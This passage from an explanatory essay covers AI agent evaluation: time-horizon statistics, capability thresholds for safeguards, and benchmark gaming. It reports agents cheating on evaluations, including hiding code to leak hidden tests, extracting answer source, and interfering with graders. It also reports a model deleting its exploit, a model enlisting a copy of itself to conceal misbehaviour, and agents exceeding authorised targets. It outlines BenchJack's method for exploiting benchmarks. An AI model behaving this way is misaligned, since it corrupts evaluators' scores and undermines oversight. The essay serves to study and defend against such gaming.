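Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR describes it as something of an afterthought and calculates it from the same two-parameter fitted curve as the 50% horizon instead of measuring it separately. An agent's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the agent improves on very hard tasks, because the improvement flattens the curve.

Better results can also lower the 50% horizon. In one check, METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a pass. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

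Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues instead that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR's method ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR had not tried statistical models that treat difficulty separately from length, so its checks don't settle whether the 80% horizons are too long.

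The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. A few tasks can change a horizon just as much. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over seven without the publicly available tasks, almost entirely because this removes its high scores on five research tasks from RE-Bench.

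Most of these changes stay within METR's published intervals. They barely affect the long-run trend, which covers tasks from seconds to hours, but are very important to anyone judging whether an agent can do a particular one-hour job. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating software by sight than for its usual tasks. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models and found that the effect of task length varies by kind of work. From the shortest tasks to the longest, average partial scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A company should therefore run the agent on its own tasks and use the horizon only to decide which tasks are worth trying.

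### Time horizons from partial scores

A time horizon also depends on whether runs are scored as pass or fail or given partial scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two when Kwa and colleagues used partial scores. These capture more information from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, where the model reached the human pass mark in only 4% of its runs, so its partial progress almost always counted as zero under pass/fail scoring.

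But partial scores also set an easier test, and the difference can be large. The eight speed-up runs average 0.79 on the logarithmic scale, but only three of them (37.5%) reach the mean human score of 0.84. If this task were part of METR's suite, the partial scores would count as evidence that the agent's 50% horizon is longer than the task, and the pass marks as evidence that it is shorter. Neither conclusion rests on a mistake, because the agent makes most of the possible improvement nearly every time but usually falls a little short of the mean human score.

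### When a high score triggers safeguards

In the cases discussed so far, the serious error is trusting an agent that isn't good enough. Developers also test whether agents can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network, and add safeguards if the agents can. In these tests, the dangerous error is a score that is too low.

Let q be the probability that the agent has the capability, C the cost of the safeguards and D the damage they would prevent if it does. Adding the safeguards pays when

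q > C / D

If safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, they are worth adding if the chance of that damage is above 1%. The developer then needs strong evidence that the agent lacks the capability, whereas a company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs strong evidence that it has the capability. A false fail on a refund request leads to a second look, but a false fail on a hacking test could leave a dangerous agent without safeguards. Experts should therefore regrade the fails first, the reverse of the priority for a deployment decision.

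A few successes can show that an agent has a capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Agents completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in one test and 6 of 10 in a later one. A 30% success rate would be poor for a deployed agent, but it gives an attacker who can try ten times without being stopped a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Pass@k is therefore the relevant measure for showing that the capability exists, and three genuine completions are enough, at least on this network.

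The two tests are not enough to measure improvement. The 95% interval for the success rate is 11% to 60% in the first test and 31% to 83% in the second. If the true rate had been the same in both, results at least this far apart would occur about 37% of the time. The second test therefore strengthens the case that agents can complete the attack, but it is weak evidence that they improved. Any real improvement could have been small at each step. With 32 equally difficult and independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the overall rate from 30% to 60%.

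Ruling a capability out is much harder. Had all ten runs failed, the true success rate could still have been as high as 26%, and an attacker with ten tries at that rate would succeed 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. Counting failures is rarely practical on its own, so the case has to rest on several kinds of evidence:

- **How far the agent gets.** An agent that always stops at step 8 of 32 is much further from success than one that often reaches step 30, although both score zero.
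- **Whether it also fails easier tasks.** Repeated failure at the separate skills that an attack needs is better evidence than failure at the whole attack, which a single obstacle can cause.
- **Whether the evaluators got the best out of it.** Kwa and colleagues found that better instructions and scaffolds can make a very large difference. They spent two to three weeks of engineering time on each of two models and little on the others, so they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. A lower bound can rule a capability in but not out.
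- **Whether the test is hard enough.** METR considers measured horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An agent that passes nearly everything in a suite may be far more capable than the suite can show.

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of such a case. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research or through agents that copy themselves and operate outside human control. It then argued that the new model was such an improvement because its design, training and means of acting had not changed in ways critical to those risks, and because its 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

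The upper end matters most here, because the argument has to hold even if the agent is as capable as the data allow. The horizon alone could not support the conclusion, since it covers mostly software tasks and only the 50% success level. The conclusion also depends heavily on the earlier assessment of GPT-5 and on what OpenAI told METR. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account, which is a reason for some caution in reading it.

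Anthropic defines one of its thresholds by an effect instead of a test score. Its criterion for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that developers achieve in one year what would otherwise take two. One argument for such a threshold is that faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards for the next model, which is a harm regardless of benchmark scores. Requiring the doubling to be sustained keeps one unusually good release from triggering the threshold.

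However, no success rate translates directly into a speed of progress. METR points out that estimating how much agents speed up research from their time horizons would require measuring how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for agents, checking their output and doing the rest of the work themselves. Suppose researchers spend half their time on coding and agents make that part four times as fast. The research as a whole then goes 1.6 times as fast, because 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. Even if the coding took no time, the research would go only twice as fast.

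If more than half of researchers' time goes into work that agents can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, progress can't have doubled, which would rule the capability out. This assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. Because agents make coding easier, researchers might instead replace slow thinking with many more experiments.

To confirm directly that progress has crossed this threshold, a developer would have to watch it run at twice its former rate for long enough to call the change sustained. By then, the safeguards would be late. A developer with such a threshold therefore also needs an earlier warning that triggers preparation, such as agents doing a set share of research work. It has to choose that share before it knows how much acceleration the share will bring.

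## Finding passes that were not earned

The corrections for grader error assume that the errors are accidental, so a grader that passes 20% of failed runs this month will pass about 20% next month. This assumption does not hold when the agent or its developer is trying to raise the score, because a rare grading error can then become the usual way of passing.

### How pressure separates a score from its effect

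Economists call this problem Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. It can happen with AI agents even if nobody intends it, because developers often train a model on runs that a grader passed, and the training makes whatever the model did in those runs more common.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its honest attempts, but in 2% of its runs it takes a shortcut that the grader always wrongly passes. The shortcut then accounts for about 6% of passing runs. If the developer keeps only the passing runs after each round and trains the model to use the shortcut as often as those runs do, the shortcut becomes more common with each round.

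| Rounds of training | Runs that use the shortcut | Runs that pass | Runs that truly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 28% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 24% |
| 3 | 43% | 60% | 17% |
| 4 | 72% | 80% | 9% |
| 5 | 89% | 93% | 3% |

Real training would also improve the agent's honest work, and a careful developer would look for shortcuts, so the speed of the change is unrealistic. But a developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress while the agent got worse at the job.

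### Four kinds of unearned pass

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for several different things. It helps to keep them apart, because they need different remedies.

| Kind | In the speed-up example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent interferes with the grader | It changes the timing script to report a shorter time | Keep the grader where the agent can't alter it |
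| The agent finds the answer instead of working it out | It copies the author's 30-second program from a forgotten folder | Remove the answers from everything the agent can reach |
| The agent meets the letter of the task but not its purpose | It removes a slow feature that no test covers | Write a fuller success condition and test more of it |
| The developer picks favourable test conditions | It times its own agent's program on a faster machine than its competitors' | Fix the conditions in advance and publish them |

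A large share of an agent's score can be affected by finding the answer instead of working it out. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's version history. Counting those as failures would lower the score to about 61%. Its real ability could be higher, because it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

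Whether a route to a pass counts as gaming depends on the task. A programmer who finds a published fix and applies it has done the job well, and a company may want its agent to do the same. Applying a published fix is gaming only if the task is meant to test whether the agent can work out the fix itself. The success condition therefore has to list the forbidden routes.

Favourable test conditions are different because the agent can behave honestly in every run and every grade can be correct. Reviewing transcripts will therefore not reveal the problem.

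### What an attacker could exploit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited ten popular agent benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to score without doing the work. BenchJack proceeds in three stages:

1. It maps how the benchmark runs and where the agent's output reaches the grader.
2. It searches for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers had derived from past incidents.
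3. It builds an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official procedure and keeps improving it.

The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. Even so, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there are of very different kinds.

The table describes the eight classes of flaw, with remedies from the researchers' 30-item checklist.

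| Flaw | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share a machine or a process | Grade on a separate machine, and copy the agent's work there first |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep answers and grading criteria off the agent's machine |
| The grader runs text from the agent as if it were code | Treat the agent's output strictly as data, and reject anything in the wrong format |
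| The agent's text can pass for instructions to an AI judge | Mark off the agent's text clearly, and check the judge's verdicts against fixed rules |
| Loose text matching accepts wrong answers | Require near-exact matches for short answers, and test the matcher on answers that should fail |
| The grading logic has gaps, such as a task that passes without any check of its content | Run a do-nothing agent on every task, and confirm that every check actually runs |
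| The grader trusts results that the agent could have altered | Recompute the results, and verify that nobody has changed the grading scripts |
| The agent has permissions that the task doesn't need | Limit its access to files, system controls and the internet |

BenchJack reported 219 flaws across these classes. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Single-task flaws hardly changed the share of tasks that could be exploited, but one flaw in the components that all tasks share could make the whole benchmark exploitable. A shared environment was a main cause in four of the ten benchmarks, as was trust in results that the agent could alter.

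The figure of 219 is less reliable than the exploits, because it counts flaws that an AI tool reported, and some of the flaws do harm only in combination with others. In the *Veritas* audit, researchers could confirm only about half of the AI-reported faults that they tested. The near-perfect scores for no work prove that something is wrong, whatever the true number of flaws.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, only four of the ten repairs had cut the exploitable share by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The repairs held up on benchmarks that already kept the agent well separated from the grader. Where the two run in the same process, fixing one vulnerability leaves many others, so the designers have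 to rebuild the benchmark.

The researchers ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). The share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it reached zero. These four had already responded well to repair, so the result doesn't show what three rounds would do on other benchmarks. A share of zero also means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a stronger attacker might find some.

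### What agents do unprompted

BenchJack had instructions to cheat and could study the benchmark's code at length, so its results don't show how often an agent will cheat when somebody simply asks it to do a task. Evaluators have to inspect ordinary runs to find that out.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June. It counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

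METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold, though its post gives no percentage. The model's time horizon was about 24 times as long when METR counted the runs with detected cheating as successes rather than failures. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same change lengthened the horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, and METR concluded that this made no difference to its assessment.

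This comparison doesn't prove that the newer model cheats 17 times as much. METR changed its suite between the two tests, and a few gamed runs on very long tasks can lengthen a horizon more than many gamed runs on short tasks. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task influence how often a model cheats. An observed cheating rate therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up, and it includes only the cheating that reviewers noticed.

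Other researchers have found the behaviour in models from several developers. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings where they could game the task, some of them unrelated to programming. All the models sometimes did so, Grok 4 most often. *EvilGenie* (2025), a reward hacking benchmark, found explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both studies were designed to observe gaming, so their rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in everyday work.

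OpenAI reports a large improvement in its newest public model. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but going beyond an authorised target is not quite the same as gaming a score, and OpenAI designed and ran the test of its own models. The result also doesn't rule out a low rate, since even 100 runs without a case would be compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

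### Three ways to score a gamed run

Once reviewers have found the gamed runs, they have to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 pass honestly, 20 pass by gaming and 40 fail. The table applies three scoring rules to these invented runs and shows the results METR got when it applied the same rules to GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Success rate in the invented runs | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval) |
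|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100, or 40% | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Drop them | 40 of 80, or 50% | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | 60 of 100, or 60% | Over 270 hours |

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the agent would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Let H be the number of honest passes, G the number of gamed runs, N the total, and x the share of gamed runs that the agent could have passed honestly. Then

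success rate without gaming = (H + xG) / N

Counting gamed runs as failures sets x to 0, and counting them as successes sets x to 1. Dropping them assumes that the agent would have honestly passed those tasks as often as it passed the others. In the example, it passed half of the others, so dropping the gamed runs has the same effect on the score as counting ten of them as honest passes. The assumption is doubtful if agents cheat mainly on tasks they find hard.

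Dropping runs can also remove the most useful data. METR had no results left for several long tasks that would have helped greatly in estimating the horizon, so the interval for that rule extends to 11,400 hours.

The horizons differ so much partly because the fitted curve is shallow. With the slope used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 45% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours to 84%. Reclassifying a modest number of runs on long tasks could produce that difference. The two longer horizons are also well above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

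METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other evidence, mainly the long-term trend and further benchmark scores, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

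Counting gamed runs as failures is the right rule for a company that wants to use an agent, because the company doesn't get the work it asked for. The same rule can be dangerously lenient for a decision about safeguards, because the agent might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, and extracting hidden source code is evidence of skill at getting around computer security.

The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If the agent then passes four of the 20 honestly, x is 0.2 and the success rate is 44%. Evaluators who can't do this should publish the results under all three rules, as METR did.

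### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games. The agent receives no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need, so it is not simply the share of games completed.

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with one scaffold, which it calls a "harness", and 99.9% with another, for the same model and games.

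The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
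|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Adapter at the lowest setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The Adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for its 99.9% run compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run.

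The Standard score shows how models from different developers compare when they all use the same simple interface. The Adapter score measures how well Astra does with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for OpenAI's own settings. It objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. On the benchmark's public games, keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The objection is fair, because the Standard harness applies the same rules to every model but lowers scores more for models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize replies that a truly general intelligence should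 manage with the minimal interface too.

Using good settings is therefore not cheating, but comparing scores from different conditions can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread after the launch was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW had printed it without a caveat. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times as high. OpenAI's launch announcement cited the 99.9% and said that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling.

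A developer can also gain several points by trying many settings and reporting only the best. Suppose it tries ten settings, each with a true success rate of 50%, and does 100 runs per setting. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average through luck alone. METR guards against this by adjusting the scaffold on a small set of tasks and measuring performance on a separate, larger set. Developers should do the same, report every setting they tried, and give competing models an equal chance to run with their own best settings.

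### Defences and their limits

**The grader should be out of the agent's reach.** This comes first because it is hard to add later, as the failed repairs in the BenchJack audit show. For programming tasks, starting the grader on a clean machine after the agent has stopped isn't enough, because the grader has to run the agent's code, which can interfere with grading. SWE-bench restored its own test files before grading but left other files that the agent had added, and these could change the reported results. A safer design runs the submitted program in one sandbox and passes only its output to another for grading.

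Isolating the grader from the agent does not prevent unearned passes when the agent finds the answer or satisfies the task's literal wording but not its intent. The do-nothing agent on τ-bench, for example, passed tasks without touching the grader.

**The agent should not have access to the answers.** Its machine should contain no reference solution, hidden tests or version history that includes the fix, and it should have internet access only if the task needs it. Public benchmarks have a deeper problem, because a model may have seen the answers in training. All 5,000 answers to one part of NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, were in a public repository.

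Hidden tests can also leak through feedback. If the agent may submit its work several times and learns each time whether it passed, ten submissions can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions or withhold the results. But hidden tests catch a shortcut only if the shortcut fails those tests. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests added very little to what an AI judge had already detected.

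**Designers should attack their benchmark before releasing it.** A do-nothing agent is the simplest attacker, and a tool such as BenchJack is a much stronger one. After each repair, designers should try a new attack, because almost any patch looks successful when tested only against the old exploit. They should also use more than one attacking model. In the BenchJack study, the attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may miss the same flaws. Audits go out of date as models improve, so evaluators should have a benchmark audited again before using it on a much stronger model, even if it was secure at release.

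**Evaluators should review the runs that pass.** METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual review to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks for about 1,000 runs, including restarts and repairs.

People need to check the flags because even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing runs are gamed, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of the honest ones. Failing every flagged run would then fail 45 honest runs along with 80 gamed ones. Another 20 gamed runs would remain among the 875 that were not flagged. Reviewers should therefore read a random sample of unflagged passes too, although a sample of 100 would contain only about two gamed runs.

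How well a detector works depends heavily on what it has to find. The AI judge in *EvilGenie* was highly effective in clear cases, but detecting an agent's false claim that it has finished a task is much harder. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which no AI judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because confident language misled the judges.

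Agents may also learn to hide their misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI noticed and reported such behaviour, and that it avoids training on the model's written reasoning in ways that would reward concealment. But METR says it might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might only have become better at evading detection. A fall in the rate of detected gaming is reassuring only if the detector still catches cases that evaluators have planted.

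**Regrade independently.** A second team can check recorded passes without relying on the original verdict. Sediqin and colleagues did this for five agents on 108 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam. They asked four questions about each pass:

- Does the benchmark's own grader reach the same result when it grades the saved work again?
- Do the answers come from calculations or inputs in the transcript, or did the agent simply type them in?
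- Does the agent's final report match what happened?
- Does the result stay in the same band (pass, partial or fail) over five repeated runs?

Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes (22.6%) met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did. Every agent had some passes with no traceable calculation behind the answer.

The other 77% of the passes on Agents' Last Exam failed this audit, but not necessarily because the agents gamed them. An honest pass fails if the agent doesn't repeat it reliably, which was the main reason for failure on Terminal-Bench, or if nobody can run the grader again on the saved files. Both problems are good reasons to distrust a score, even when the agent didn't cheat.

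The audit can also miss cheating. If an agent invents a number and has a script print it, the number looks calculated. When the evidence is unclear, the method counts a run as gamed only if an AI judge labels it that way in at least two of three votes, because the researchers would rather miss a cheat than accuse an honest agent. Regrading the saved work with the same grader repeats that grader's mistakes. To catch them, the second team needs evidence that the first grader never used, such as new test inputs or an expert's own attempt to use the result.
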